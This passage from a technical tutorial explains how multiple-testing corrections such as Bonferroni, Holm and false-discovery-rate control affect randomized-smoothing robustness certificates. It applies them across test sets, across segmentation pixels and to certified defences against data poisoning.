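The 99.9% figure relies on h, the prior density of p_A, being roughly flat across the range that the votes leave plausible, which is about ±0.003 with 100,000 samples. This seems reasonable for photographs drawn at random and processed by an ordinary network, but not for inputs that someone has selected for their p_A. One could estimate h from a certified test set, since it yields one vote share per image, but the estimate would apply only to inputs from the same distribution. The posterior would give only the probability that the certificate overestimates p_A. The probability that the certificate is false would also depend on how far g stays robust beyond the radius that p_A justifies.

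Voráček uses a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior in a procedure that checks the votes as they come in. The prior only sets the stakes in an imaginary betting game, and the error bound holds for every p_A even if the prior is inaccurate.

Another approach is to directly limit the expected share of false certificates among those issued, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The usual tool for this is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To apply it at a fixed radius r, one would compute a p-value for each of m inputs, which is the probability that an input exactly at the threshold would receive at least as many votes as the input did. One would then sort the p-values, find the largest j for which the j-th smallest is at most jq/m, and certify the j inputs with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate is at most q.

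In the example with 100 robust inputs among 10,000, setting q to 0.001 would lower the p-value cutoff from 0.001 to about 0.00001. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, an input would then need about 84,630 votes instead of 84,490. This small increase would reduce the worst-case false share from 9% to 0.1%.

Researchers working on smoothing certificates seem not to have used either the posterior or the false discovery rate so far. Controlling the false discovery rate is vulnerable to the kind of attacker that certificates are meant to guard against, because the cutoff depends on all the inputs in the batch. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) shows that under some conditions an attacker can break the procedure's control by altering a few test scores, and sometimes just one. Changing one image could therefore alter the certificates of others, which cannot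 happen when CERTIFY treats each image separately.

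## What happens when thousands of inputs are certified?

A false certificate is unlikely at any one input, but researchers certify whole test sets, and a risk of one in a thousand adds up over 10,000 images. Someone who has run CERTIFY on m inputs might make any of these claims:

- each certificate, considered separately, had a chance of at most α of being false;
- only a few of the m certificates are false;
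- all m certificates are true.

Proposition 2 directly supports only a claim about each certificate taken separately, and papers still state their guarantees in that form. *Double Down on Defense*, for example, states that the guarantee for one input holds with probability at least 1 − α "over the certification samples". A further argument is needed to limit the number of false certificates or rule them out.

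### The expected number of false certificates

Let B be the number of false certificates among the m inputs. Each input adds at most α to the expected value of B, which is therefore at most mα. If CERTIFY draws fresh noise for each input, the outcomes are independent, and all the certificates hold with probability at least (1 − α)^m. The family-wise error rate, which is the probability that at least one certificate is false, is then at most

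1 − (1 − α)^m.

Independence also limits how far B can rise above its expected value. Its upper tail is no heavier than that of a binomial count with m trials and success probability α.

| Upper limits at α = 0.001, with independent noise | m = 500 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular certificate is false | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of false certificates | 0.5 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one false certificate | 39% | 99.995% |
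| Number of false certificates, with 99.9% confidence | 4 | 21 |

With 500 inputs, the most likely outcome is no false certificates, but with 10,000, the probability that at least one certificate is false could be close to 1, even though the guarantee holds for each input separately.

A two-class linear classifier comes close to these limits because every overestimate of p_A produces a false certificate. About 10 of 10,000 inputs would receive false certificates.

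When the radius is fixed in advance, the number of false certificates is usually far smaller. In the example with p_A spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, only about 2 in a million certificates go to inputs whose p_A is below the required threshold, and 10,000 inputs would produce at most about 0.006 false certificates on average.

### From approximate to true certified accuracy

A table of certified accuracy needs a statement about the number of false certificates that holds for any distribution of p_A. Cohen and colleagues derive one in an appendix (Theorem 6). The theorem converts approximate certified accuracy into a lower bound on the true share of test inputs at which g is correct and robust at radius r. The bound fails with probability at most ρ, which the user chooses.

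Let m_good be the number of test inputs with z_i = 1, meaning that g is correct everywhere within r of the input, and let m_bad be the number of other test inputs. Both numbers are unknown. We observe only Y, the number of test inputs for which CERTIFY returns the correct class and a radius of at least r.

1. Split Y into Y_good, the certificates at inputs that have the property, and Y_bad, the certificates at inputs that lack it.
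2. Each of the m_bad inputs contributes to Y_bad with probability at most α. The expected value of Y_bad is therefore at most αm_bad, and its variance is at most m_bad α(1 − α), provided that α is no more than 1/2.
3. Apply Bernstein's inequality. For a sum of independent quantities between 0 and 1 with total variance v, the probability that the sum exceeds its mean by more than √(2vt) + t/3 is at most e^(−t). Setting t = log(1/ρ) gives, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

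   Y_bad ≤ αm_bad + √(2m_bad α(1 − α) log(1/ρ)) + log(1/ρ)/3.

4. CERTIFY may miss some inputs that have the property, so m_good is at least Y_good, which equals Y − Y_bad. Substitute the bound on Y_bad.
5. In the term αm_bad, write m_bad as m − m_good and collect the terms in m_good on the left, which produces a factor of 1 − α. Under the square root, replace m_bad with the larger number m, which is known.
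6. Divide by m(1 − α).

The result is

m_good/m ≥ (1/(1 − α)) · [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) log(1/ρ)/m) − log(1/ρ)/(3m)].

With α = ρ = 0.001 and 500 test images, the three deductions in the bracket are 0.10, 0.53 and 0.46 percentage points, about 1.1 points in all. An approximate certified accuracy of 49% becomes a guaranteed 48.0%. With 10,000 images and the same α and ρ, the deductions total 0.24 points, and the 43% that the σ = 0.5 classifier reached on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 becomes 42.8%.

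The correction is small because false certificates are rare and so have a small variance, which Bernstein's inequality takes into account. The simpler Hoeffding inequality, which uses only the range of each quantity, would require a deduction of 8.3 points at m = 500. Exact binomial tails give slightly tighter bounds than Bernstein's inequality, with at most 4 false certificates among 500 and 21 among 10,000, compared with 5 and 24. The deductions are then 0.8 and 0.21 points.

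Cohen and colleagues measured the correction on an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They certified 500 test images at α = 0.001, computed the approximate certified accuracy at each radius, and applied Theorem 6 with ρ = 0.001. The corrected and uncorrected curves almost overlap. The team called the difference negligible and, for simplicity, published only the uncorrected figures, labeled "approximate". They also used approximate figures when comparing smoothing with a method by Wong and colleagues whose guarantees are deterministic.

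That was a reasonable decision for most of their results, though the corrected curve is weaker than it looks. The bound holds separately at each radius, so a 99.9% guarantee for all seven radii together would need ρ/7 at each, which raises the deduction at m = 500 to about 1.3 points. The deduction also stays the same when accuracy is low, so the 12% at radius 3 would fall to 10.9%, a loss of nearly a tenth of the score. This loss does not appear in the check because the σ = 0.25 classifier used there cannot certify any radius above 0.95. Even so, the choice of which 500 images to test adds more uncertainty than the noise does.

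### Making all the certificates hold at once

The simplest way to guarantee every certificate is a union bound. The probability that at least one of m events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if CERTIFY runs at level α/m on each of m inputs, the family-wise error rate is at most α. This is the Bonferroni correction. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies it to the classes at a single input and notes that it controls the family-wise error rate even for dependent tests.

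Dividing a total error probability of 0.001 equally among the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set gives 10⁻⁷ per image. The table shows how this changes the certified radius with 100,000 samples.

| Total error of 0.001 shared among | α per input | Largest possible radius | Radius for 90,000 votes at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input | 10⁻³ | 3.81σ | 0.632 |
| 500 inputs | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.65σ | 0.628 |
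| 10,000 inputs | 10⁻⁷ | 3.60σ | 0.627 |

A union bound over the test set lowers certified accuracy only slightly at radii away from the ceiling. Between radii 0.5 and 0.75, the certified accuracy of the σ = 0.5 classifier on CIFAR-10 drops from 43% to 32%, or about 0.4 points for every 0.01 of radius. The union bound shortens radii in this range by about 0.005, so it should lower certified accuracy by about 0.2 points.

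That is roughly what Theorem 6 deducts for 10,000 images, and the union bound guarantees more. If every certificate is true, Y/m cannot exceed the true certified accuracy at any radius, so the whole curve holds at once without a further deduction. For 500 images, the union bound also lowers accuracy much less. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, accuracy falls from 46% at radius 0.5 to 37% at radius 1, so losing about 0.004 in radius lowers it by less than 0.1 points, compared with 1.1 for Theorem 6. However, anyone can apply Theorem 6 to a published figure, while the union bound requires the vote counts for each image, though no new samples.

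The union bound can greatly reduce certified accuracy at radii near the ceiling. Over 10,000 images, it would lower the ceiling of Sun and colleagues' σ = 0.25 classifier for CIFAR-10 from 0.80 to 0.74, so certified accuracy at radius 0.75 would fall from 35.3% to 0.

More samples can offset this. The ceiling depends on log(1/α)/n, so lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ while keeping the ceiling fixed takes 7/3 times as many samples. At the 15 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, certifying the full test set would take about 42 hours, and the extra samples would raise that to about 97.

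Holm's correction improves on Bonferroni for certificates at a fixed radius. It sorts the inputs by p-value, tests the smallest against α/m, the next against α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), which deals with many outputs of one input, describes it as strictly better. Over a test set the gain is small. If 43% of 10,000 inputs have already passed, the next one is tested at α/5,700 instead of α/10,000, which at radius 0.5 and σ = 0.5 lowers the number of votes it needs from 84,730 by roughly a dozen.

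A deployed system has no fixed number of inputs m, but a union bound can still cover an unlimited stream if the error levels add up to α. Voráček uses levels α/(k(k + 1)), which sum to exactly α over all k, to check the votes at one input repeatedly as samples accumulate. Giving the k-th input in a stream that same level would make every certificate the system ever issues hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. The millionth input would then have an error level of about 10⁻¹⁵, and with 100,000 samples its largest certifiable radius would still be 3.39σ.

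### Which guarantee does a user need?

The per-input guarantee is enough for someone who relies on one prediction and did not choose it because of its certificate. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) gives the example of a loan or parole decision, where one wants to know that nobody manipulated the training data to force the outcome. A loan applicant's certificate is equally likely to be false whether the lender certifies one application that day or 10,000.

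The effect of false certificates on a test-set score depends on how many there are. Ten among 10,000 would change the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it matters little that at least one almost certainly exists.

Some conclusions, such as a claim about the least robust prediction in a set, require every certificate to hold. The same applies when somebody selects certificates after seeing them. Suppose a linear classifier has p_A = 0.9 at each of 10,000 inputs and σ = 0.5, so that every true radius is 0.64. If each input has a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, about 10 of the returned radii will be too long, and anyone who reports the largest one will almost certainly report a false certificate. The excess is only about 0.002 in this case, but α does not limit it.

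A calculation that combines bounds from many inputs can also require every bound to be valid. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) sets a threshold from n calibration inputs and computes the bound for each at confidence 1 − δ/n, so that all n bounds are valid simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

### When inputs share their noise

The proof of Theorem 6 assumes that outcomes at different inputs are independent. That assumption fails if several inputs share the same noise, for example when a program resets its random number generator before each image. The votes at any one image still follow a binomial distribution, so each certificate remains valid at level α. But an unlucky set of noise vectors can produce false certificates for many similar images at once.

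If 10,000 inputs each have exactly a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, they might all fail independently, or all 10,000 might always fail together. They might also form ten independent clusters of 1,000, where the inputs in each cluster always fail together.

| | Independent failures | Ten clusters | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of false certificates | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one | 99.995% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
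| Chance of more than 24 | 0.005% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The expected number of false certificates is the same in every column, because expectations add whether or not the errors are independent. With ρ = 0.001, the Bernstein step in Theorem 6 would bound the chance of more than 24 false certificates at 0.1%. With ten clusters, that chance is 1%, and when it happens, at least 1,000 certificates are false.

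The formula 1 − (1 − α)^m also depends on the errors being independent across inputs. Clustering makes the chance of at least one false certificate smaller than the formula gives, but other kinds of dependence can make it larger. For example, with α = 0.001 and 500 inputs, the chance is 50% instead of 39% if no two false certificates occur together. The union bound, mα, still holds in that case.

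Without independence, the number of false certificates can be bounded only through its expected value. By Markov's inequality, the chance that k or more of m certificates are false is at most mα/k. For 10,000 inputs at α = 0.001, this bound still allows a 0.1% chance that all the certificates are false. At α = 10⁻⁶, it guarantees with 99.9% confidence that at most 9 are false. But at α = 10⁻⁷, the radii are only slightly shorter, and the union bound guarantees with the same confidence that none are false. With shared noise, it therefore makes sense to choose α so that all the certificates hold at once.

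### Certificates against data poisoning

Sharing is unavoidable in some defences against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data instead of the input. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) certifies bagging, which draws N random subsamples of k training examples each, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. If the attacker has poisoned only a few examples, most subsamples contain none of them, so most votes are unaffected. The certificate for a test input gives how many training examples an attacker could modify, delete or insert without changing the winning class.

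Here the vote shares are probabilities over random subsamples, and each subsample requires training a network. Drawing N = 1,000 fresh subsamples for each of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, would mean training 10 million networks. Jia and colleagues instead train 1,000 networks and use them for every test image. If those subsamples happen to favour one digit, they can inflate its vote share at many test images at once.

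They use a union bound, also called a Bonferroni correction. To certify e test inputs, they replace α with α/e when computing the bounds for each input. Those bounds already divide the error among the c classes, so each individual bound runs at level α/(ec), which is 10⁻⁸ for α = 0.001, 10,000 test images and ten classes. By their Theorem 3, the probability of an incorrect certificate for at least one test input is at most α. The correction does not require independence, so the theorem holds even though all the inputs share the same networks.

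The extra division by e weakens the certificate only slightly here. Suppose all 1,000 networks agree on a test image. The lower bound on the winning class's vote share is 0.991 at level α/c and 0.982 at level α/(ec). With subsamples of 30 from the 60,000 training images, their formula for modified training examples gives a certificate that covers 1,334 modified images at the first level and 1,300 at the second. Certified accuracy also changed relatively little with α in their experiments.

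Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 poisoned training images. All the certificates hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence, so this figure is a lower bound on the true certified accuracy for those test images. The "approximate" accuracies published for ordinary smoothing need a correction before they have this property.

*RAB* (2020) also uses one set of networks for every test input, but it computes confidence bounds separately for each input at α = 0.001 instead of dividing α among the inputs. It defends against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input to trigger a chosen error. The method trains 1,000 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, each on a copy of the training set with fresh Gaussian noise. For each trained network, it generates a fixed noise vector from a hash of the network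 and adds that vector to every test image.

At that level, the expected share of test images with false certificates is at most 0.1%, provided each certificate is valid on its own. Theorem 6 does not apply because the images share the same networks, so the results for a whole test set have no comparable high-probability bound. A union bound over 10,000 test images would lower the largest certifiable radius for a single poisoned training example from 2.46σ to 2.14σ. This 13% reduction is larger than the 6% in ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples because there are only 1,000 samples here. Making up for it would require training more networks.

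Computing the vote shares exactly avoids the problem, and *RAB* includes an algorithm that does this for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Rosenfeld describes another way to avoid it, for attacks that flip training labels. The method randomly flips labels as its smoothing noise and fits a linear classifier by least squares to features from a pretrained network. For a fixed test input, the prediction then depends on a weighted sum of the noisy labels. Because the flips are independent, a Chernoff bound, a formula that limits the tail of such a sum, gives a guaranteed lower bound on the winning class's probability without sampling.

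Certificates computed in this way have no failure probability α, so any number of them hold simultaneously. On a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7, the method kept a certified accuracy of 75% against flips of 4% of the training labels, a level that made an undefended network do worse than random guessing. However, the formula is conservative. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) derives tight certificates for the same attack, but they are again subject to sampling error because the vote probabilities have to be estimated from an ensemble of trained models.

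## How is the error divided when one input needs many certificates?

Some tasks need many certificates for one input. In image segmentation, a network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel, and an attacker might try to change any of these labels. Images in Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, have 1024 × 2048 pixels, so one image needs about 2.1 million certificates. If each had a 0.1% chance of being false, an image could contain about 2,100 false certificates on average.

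Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) explain in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* why two direct ways of applying CERTIFY fail. The first treats the complete labelling of the image as a single class, which must win more than half of the votes. Even if each pixel changed its label in only one noisy copy in a million, independently of the others, 88% of the copies would contain at least one change. The second runs CERTIFY on every pixel and assigns the image the smallest radius, so a single pixel on the edge between a car and the road can make that radius tiny or force an abstention on the whole image.

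### SegCertify

Their own algorithm, SegCertify, abstains on the unstable pixels and certifies the rest. The user fixes a threshold τ, at least 1/2 and below 1. A pixel deserves a certificate if its top class has a probability above τ under the smoothing noise. By the robustness theorem, that class then keeps its majority under any perturbation of the whole image shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ),

which is about 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. All certified pixels have this same radius. At its published settings for street scenes, the algorithm works as follows.

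1. Draw 10 samples of noise, segment each noisy image, and take the most frequent class at each pixel as a guess.
2. Draw 100 fresh samples and count how often the guessed class recurs at each pixel.
3. For each pixel, compute the p-value of that count at a true probability of τ.
4. Apply a multiple-testing correction to the N p-values, so that the family-wise error rate for the image is at most α.
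5. Return the guessed class at the pixels that pass, and abstain at the others.

Fischer and colleagues state the guarantee slightly too strongly. They claim in their theorem that the thresholded model returns the same label on the perturbed image, but their proof rules out only a switch to another class. A class with probability 0.76 may drop to just above 0.5 within the radius, and the model would then abstain.

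Each run of the network labels every pixel at once, so all 2.1 million pixels share the same 100 noise vectors. Sharing them saves a great deal of computation but makes the votes at different pixels dependent on one another. The correction must therefore work under any form of dependence, as Bonferroni's and Holm's both do. Resampling methods can estimate the dependence and exploit it, but Fischer and colleagues consider them infeasible for so many pixels.

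### Holm's step-down rule

Holm's correction, described in the previous section, compares the smallest p-value with α/N, the next smallest with α/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its level. Here is an example with five tests and α = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni level | Holm level | Result under Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | certify |
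| 2 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | certify |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | certify |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.025 | stop and abstain |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.01 | 0.05 | abstain |

Bonferroni certifies one pixel and Holm certifies three. The fifth p-value is below its own level, but the rule has already stopped.

Holm's rule can certify more pixels with the same error guarantee. Suppose that m of the N pixels should not be certified. By the time the rule reaches the first of these, it has certified at most N − m others, so the current level is at most α/m. The rule can therefore make an error only if at least one of the m pixels has a p-value of α/m or less, which has probability at most α by the union bound.

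### Why 100 samples are enough

With α = 0.001 and 2.1 million pixels, the Bonferroni level is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A pixel can meet this level with 100 samples if they all agree, since the p-value at τ = 0.75 is then 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The minimum is 75 unanimous samples, compared with 25 for a single pixel tested at α = 0.001. The minimum only triples for 2.1 million pixels because it grows with the logarithm of the number of pixels.

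The correction has a larger effect on pixels where the votes are not unanimous. Bonferroni raises the number of votes a pixel needs from 89 to 98 out of 100. A pixel with a top-class probability of 0.9 should be certified at τ = 0.75, but its chance of reaching 98 votes is only about 0.2%, compared with 70% for reaching 89. With 1,000 samples, the required share would fall to about 83% and such a pixel would almost always pass, but the network would have to run roughly ten times as often.

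The number of samples also limits τ. A pixel can pass only if τⁿ is at most α/N, so the highest usable threshold is about 0.81 with 100 samples and 0.93 with 300. With 300 samples, Fischer and colleagues saw accuracy decline slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then collapse, because even a pixel with unanimous votes could no longer pass.

### Results on street scenes

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 Cityscapes images at α = 0.001, using a network trained with noise of σ = 0.25. They measured accuracy as the share of pixels that receive both the correct label and a certificate. At half scale, the program shrinks the noisy image, segments it, and enlarges the result, so the certificates still apply to the full-size image.

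| Scale | σ | τ | Samples | Radius | Certified accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 82% | 16% |

At full scale and σ = 0.25, the same network without smoothing labels 91% of the pixels correctly, and a network not trained on noise reaches 97%. Certification therefore lowers accuracy by only three points beyond the loss from training on noise. Shrinking the image helps at σ = 0.5 because it averages out some of the noise.

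The radii are small for images of this size. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million colour values, and changing each by one brightness step out of 255 gives a perturbation of length 9.8. The largest radius in the table is less than a tenth of that length.

Holm certified slightly more than Bonferroni. The difference in accuracy was at most about 0.2 percentage points at a single scale, and reached 1.25 points when the network combined its results from several scales. Fischer and colleagues say the gap is small because most pixels seem to have a p_A far from τ. Holm also can't certify many more pixels because it lowers the required number of votes from 98 to 97 only after about 77% of the pixels have passed, and to 96 only after about 97% have. Fischer and colleagues still recommend Holm, which takes about 0.1 seconds of the 93 seconds spent on each image at full scale.

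The number of certificates matters less than how stable the labels are under noise. Fischer and colleagues also segmented three-dimensional models of objects into their parts, with only 2,048 points per object. With 1,000 samples, σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, their best network had a certified accuracy of 78% and abstained on 16% of the points. Noise can move a point from one part of an object to another, which changes its correct label.

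### The guarantee covers one image

SegCertify's α is an upper bound on the probability, over the noise drawn for one image, that at least one pixel in that image has a false certificate. Across the 100 test images, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 9.5% if the noise is drawn independently for each image. Because the pixels in an image share the same noise draws, false certificates could cover a whole region.

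A guarantee that covers all 100 images together requires dividing the error across the images too, as described in the previous section. The Bonferroni level per pixel then drops to about 5 × 10⁻¹², and a pixel needs all 100 votes, instead of 98, to be certified. With more than about 1,500 images, 100 samples would be too few to certify any pixel at τ = 0.75.

### Tolerating a few false pixels

For many uses, one wrongly certified pixel among two million does no harm. Lehmann and Romano's *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* proposes limiting the probability of k or more errors, the k-family-wise error rate (k-FWER). The ordinary family-wise error rate is the case k = 1.

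The simplest procedure tests every pixel at level kα/N. By Markov's inequality, the probability of k or more false certificates is then at most α. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010) gives a step-down version, which uses the level kα/N for the k smallest p-values and kα/(N − j + k) for the j-th smallest when j > k. With k = 1, this is Holm's rule.

Suppose a user accepts false certificates on up to 0.1% of a Cityscapes image, or 2,097 pixels. Testing every pixel at kα/N lowers the number of votes required from 98 to 94. A pixel with a top-class probability of 0.95 then has a 77% chance of passing, instead of 12%. Uncorrected tests also allow about 2,100 false certificates on average, but a particular image may have far more. Under k-FWER control, the probability of exceeding 2,097 is at most 0.1%.

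In simulations with a million components, Fischer and colleagues found that tolerating even one error greatly increased the number of certificates. The gain depends on the sample size. For a Cityscapes image with 100 samples, testing at 2α/N would still require 98 votes. The tolerated errors may also lie close together. If 2,097 pixels were wrong, they could fill a block of about 46 × 46 pixels, which could cover a distant pedestrian.

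A fixed budget also works less well when few pixels pass, because the same number of errors is a larger share of the certificates. *Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing* (2007) describes step-down procedures that instead limit the probability that the share of false certificates exceeds some γ. At step j they set k to γj rounded down, plus one, so the budget grows with the number of certificates issued.

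### Coarser labels instead of abstentions

At many unstable pixels, the network's prediction switches between related classes, such as car and truck. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdaptiveCertify, an algorithm that certifies such a pixel as "vehicle" instead of abstaining. It uses the first batch of samples to compare the network's average scores for the two leading classes at each pixel, and assigns a coarser label when the scores are closer. It then draws fresh samples, counts a vote for car or truck as a vote for vehicle, and applies the same tests and the same α per image as SegCertify.

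A coarser label gets at least as many votes as any class within it, so its p-value cannot be higher. AdaptiveCertify therefore never abstains more often than SegCertify on the same votes. Over 100 images from each dataset, it reduced abstentions from 7.3% to 5.2% on Cityscapes and from 21.7% to 14.2% on COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes. At the boundaries between objects in Cityscapes, abstentions fell from 19.3% to 13.7%.

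The certificate also guarantees less, since an attacker may still change the predicted class from car to truck. Anani and colleagues therefore score a correct label that covers G of K classes as 1 − log G / log K. A label covering 4 of 19 classes scores 0.53, and a single class scores 1. The average gain by this measure is small, from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.52 to 0.54 on COCO-Stuff.

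### Collective certificates

SegCertify checks each pixel as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for it, although the attacker has to use the same perturbed image for all pixels. A collective certificate uses this restriction to guarantee that a minimum number of pixels keep their labels, but it does not identify which ones.

Suppose the labels of two pixels depend on opposite halves of an image, and each label is certified up to a radius of 1. Neither label is individually certified against a perturbation of length 1.2. But changing both labels would take a length of at least 1 in each half, or √2 ≈ 1.41 in total, so at least one label stays the same.

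An earlier certificate by Schuchardt and colleagues required each output to depend only on a small, known part of the input. Modern segmentation networks use the whole image to predict each label, though they usually rely most on nearby pixels. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* divides the image into a grid and smooths each cell's labels with a different noise distribution, adding weak noise near the cell and stronger noise farther away. These certificates show how sensitive each label is to changes in each part of the image. A linear program then finds the division of the attacker's budget that breaks the most certificates, and the guarantee is the number left unbroken.

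With ordinary smoothing, which uses equal noise everywhere, this calculation gives no improvement. Every certificate covers a ball around the same image, so any perturbation of a given length falls outside every ball with a smaller radius. The collective count also requires the individual certificates to hold simultaneously, so it still needs a correction for multiple tests.

### Dividing the error among classes

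Certifying even one label at one input can require several estimates. The full radius formula needs an upper bound on p_B, which CERTIFY does not estimate, and nobody knows in advance which class is the runner-up. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* starts from simultaneous bounds on all c classes, each at level α/c, which is one in a million for ImageNet's thousand classes when α = 0.001.

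The method merges most of the classes to soften this correction. It uses a first batch of samples to identify the leader and the runner-up, then puts the remaining classes in one bucket. If the bucket has more votes than the runner-up, the method takes the largest class out of the bucket and checks again. This usually leaves 3 to 5 groups, so each bound uses an error level between α/5 and α/3. Suppose the leader gets 45% of 10,000 votes and the runner-up gets 20%. CERTIFY would abstain, while bounds at α/1000 give a radius of about 0.29σ and bounds at α/4 give about 0.31σ.

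The paper also argues that earlier work, including Voráček's, was wrong to use α/2 for each of the two bounds. The criticism is right if all the class probabilities need valid bounds, or if the same votes both select the leader and estimate its probability. But α/2 is enough for the radius if separate samples select the leader, as in CERTIFY. The true runner-up is then a fixed, though unknown, class. The largest upper bound among the rivals is at least as high as the runner-up's, so the certificate can fail only if the runner-up's bound or the leader's bound fails. The choice makes little difference in the example, where α/2 and α/4 both give about 0.31σ.

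Segmentation can combine both kinds of correction. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies road segmentation from a camera image and a depth image when an attacker may alter a limited number of pixels in each. For every pixel, it divides the error among the classes and finds the smallest error level at which the certificate would hold. It then treats these levels as p-values and applies Holm's rule across the image, with 100 samples and a total α of 0.001.

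## What makes the stated α invalid?

Dividing α among pixels or classes only works if each test errs no more often than its stated level. CERTIFY meets that requirement under these conditions:

- The user fixes the input x, the classifier f and the noise level σ before anyone draws the noise.
- The noise samples are independent, and the ones that estimate p_A play no part in choosing the class.
- The number of samples does not depend on how the votes turn out.
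- The user runs the procedure once and accepts the result, even if it abstains.
- f classifies each noisy copy without any memory of earlier ones.
- The computer's arithmetic matches the mathematics of the theorem.

A returned class and radius look the same whether or not these conditions held. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) illustrates the condition on memory with a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards. At the usual settings, the first nine images would all get the largest possible radius for the first class. A less contrived case is a network left in training mode with batch normalisation, which rescales each image using statistics from the others in its batch.

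### Keeping the best of several runs

Suppose a user runs CERTIFY ten times on one image, with fresh noise each time, and keeps the largest radius. The kept certificate can be false only if at least one of the ten is false, which has probability at most

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

For a two-class linear classifier, the error rate comes close to this limit.

Repeating the procedure until it stops abstaining is worse, because the number of runs has no limit. At an input where two classes are almost tied, CERTIFY returns a certificate in about one run in a thousand, so 1,000 runs have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. Trying different random seeds until one gives a good result has the same effect.

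Running each of the ten tests at α/10 would restore the guarantee, but pooling the samples into one test is better. If p_A is 0.9, taking the best of ten runs of 100,000 samples each, without this correction, gives a lower bound of about 0.8985 on average, with an error rate of up to 1%. A single test on all million samples gives about 0.8991, with an error rate of at most 0.1%. Pooling therefore gives a larger radius for the same amount of computation, and it is valid as long as the user decides on the million samples in advance.

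### Choosing the class, σ or the radius from the same votes

CERTIFY estimates p_A from fresh samples because the samples used to choose the class tend to overstate its probability. For example, if ten classes are equally likely, the class with the most votes out of 100 gets about 15 on average, which would give an estimate of 15% when the true probability is 10%.

The requirement that p_low exceed 1/2 limits how much reusing votes can increase the error probability. If two classes each have probability 1/2, either one may lead by luck and pass the test, so the error probability can reach 2α instead of α. If p_A is 0.9, the same class leads practically every time, and reusing the votes makes no difference.

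Choosing σ separately for each input causes a problem that a smaller α cannot fix. Suppose a user certifies an image at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and keeps the largest radius. The three tests raise the error probability to at most 0.3%, which the user could correct by dividing α by three, using a union bound. But each σ defines a different smoothed classifier. The system might use σ = 1.0 for the original image and 0.25 for an altered one, and a certificate for the first classifier does not cover the second. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using the same σ for every input. Sun and colleagues vary σ, but they also smooth the model that sets it. Picking the best σ for each row of a results table is less of a concern, since each row still describes one classifier applied to every image.

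Choosing how to split α after seeing the votes causes a similar problem. *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces the algorithm T-CERTIFY, which bounds p_A at level α′ and p_B at level α − α′, then puts both bounds into the full radius formula. In the paper's experiments, T-CERTIFY tries ten splits on the same votes, giving between a tenth and all of α to the bound on p_A, and returns the largest radius.

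The proof shows that the error is at most α for one split fixed in advance, but the algorithm does not fix the split in advance. The lower bound on p_A is highest when it is allotted all of α, so the chance that it is too high at any of the ten splits is at most α. The bound on p_B never receives more than 0.9α, so the chance that it fails at any split is at most 0.9α. The algorithm's total error is therefore at most 1.9α, or 0.19%, and running the whole algorithm at α/1.9 would bring this limit down to the stated α.

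To reduce uncertainty when comparing T-CERTIFY with CERTIFY, Feng and colleagues also used the same samples to choose the class and compute the radius. This adds at most another α to the error, which was still below 0.3% in their experiments. The stated 0.1% is unproven, but the difference is too small to undermine their finding that T-CERTIFY certifies more images.

### Drawing more samples after a failed attempt

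Many inputs don't need 100,000 samples. If only two of the first ten votes go to the guessed class, there is little point in continuing. At other inputs, even 100,000 samples are too few, but Voráček points out that the failed attempt has already used up the whole allowed error probability α, leaving none for another attempt with more samples.

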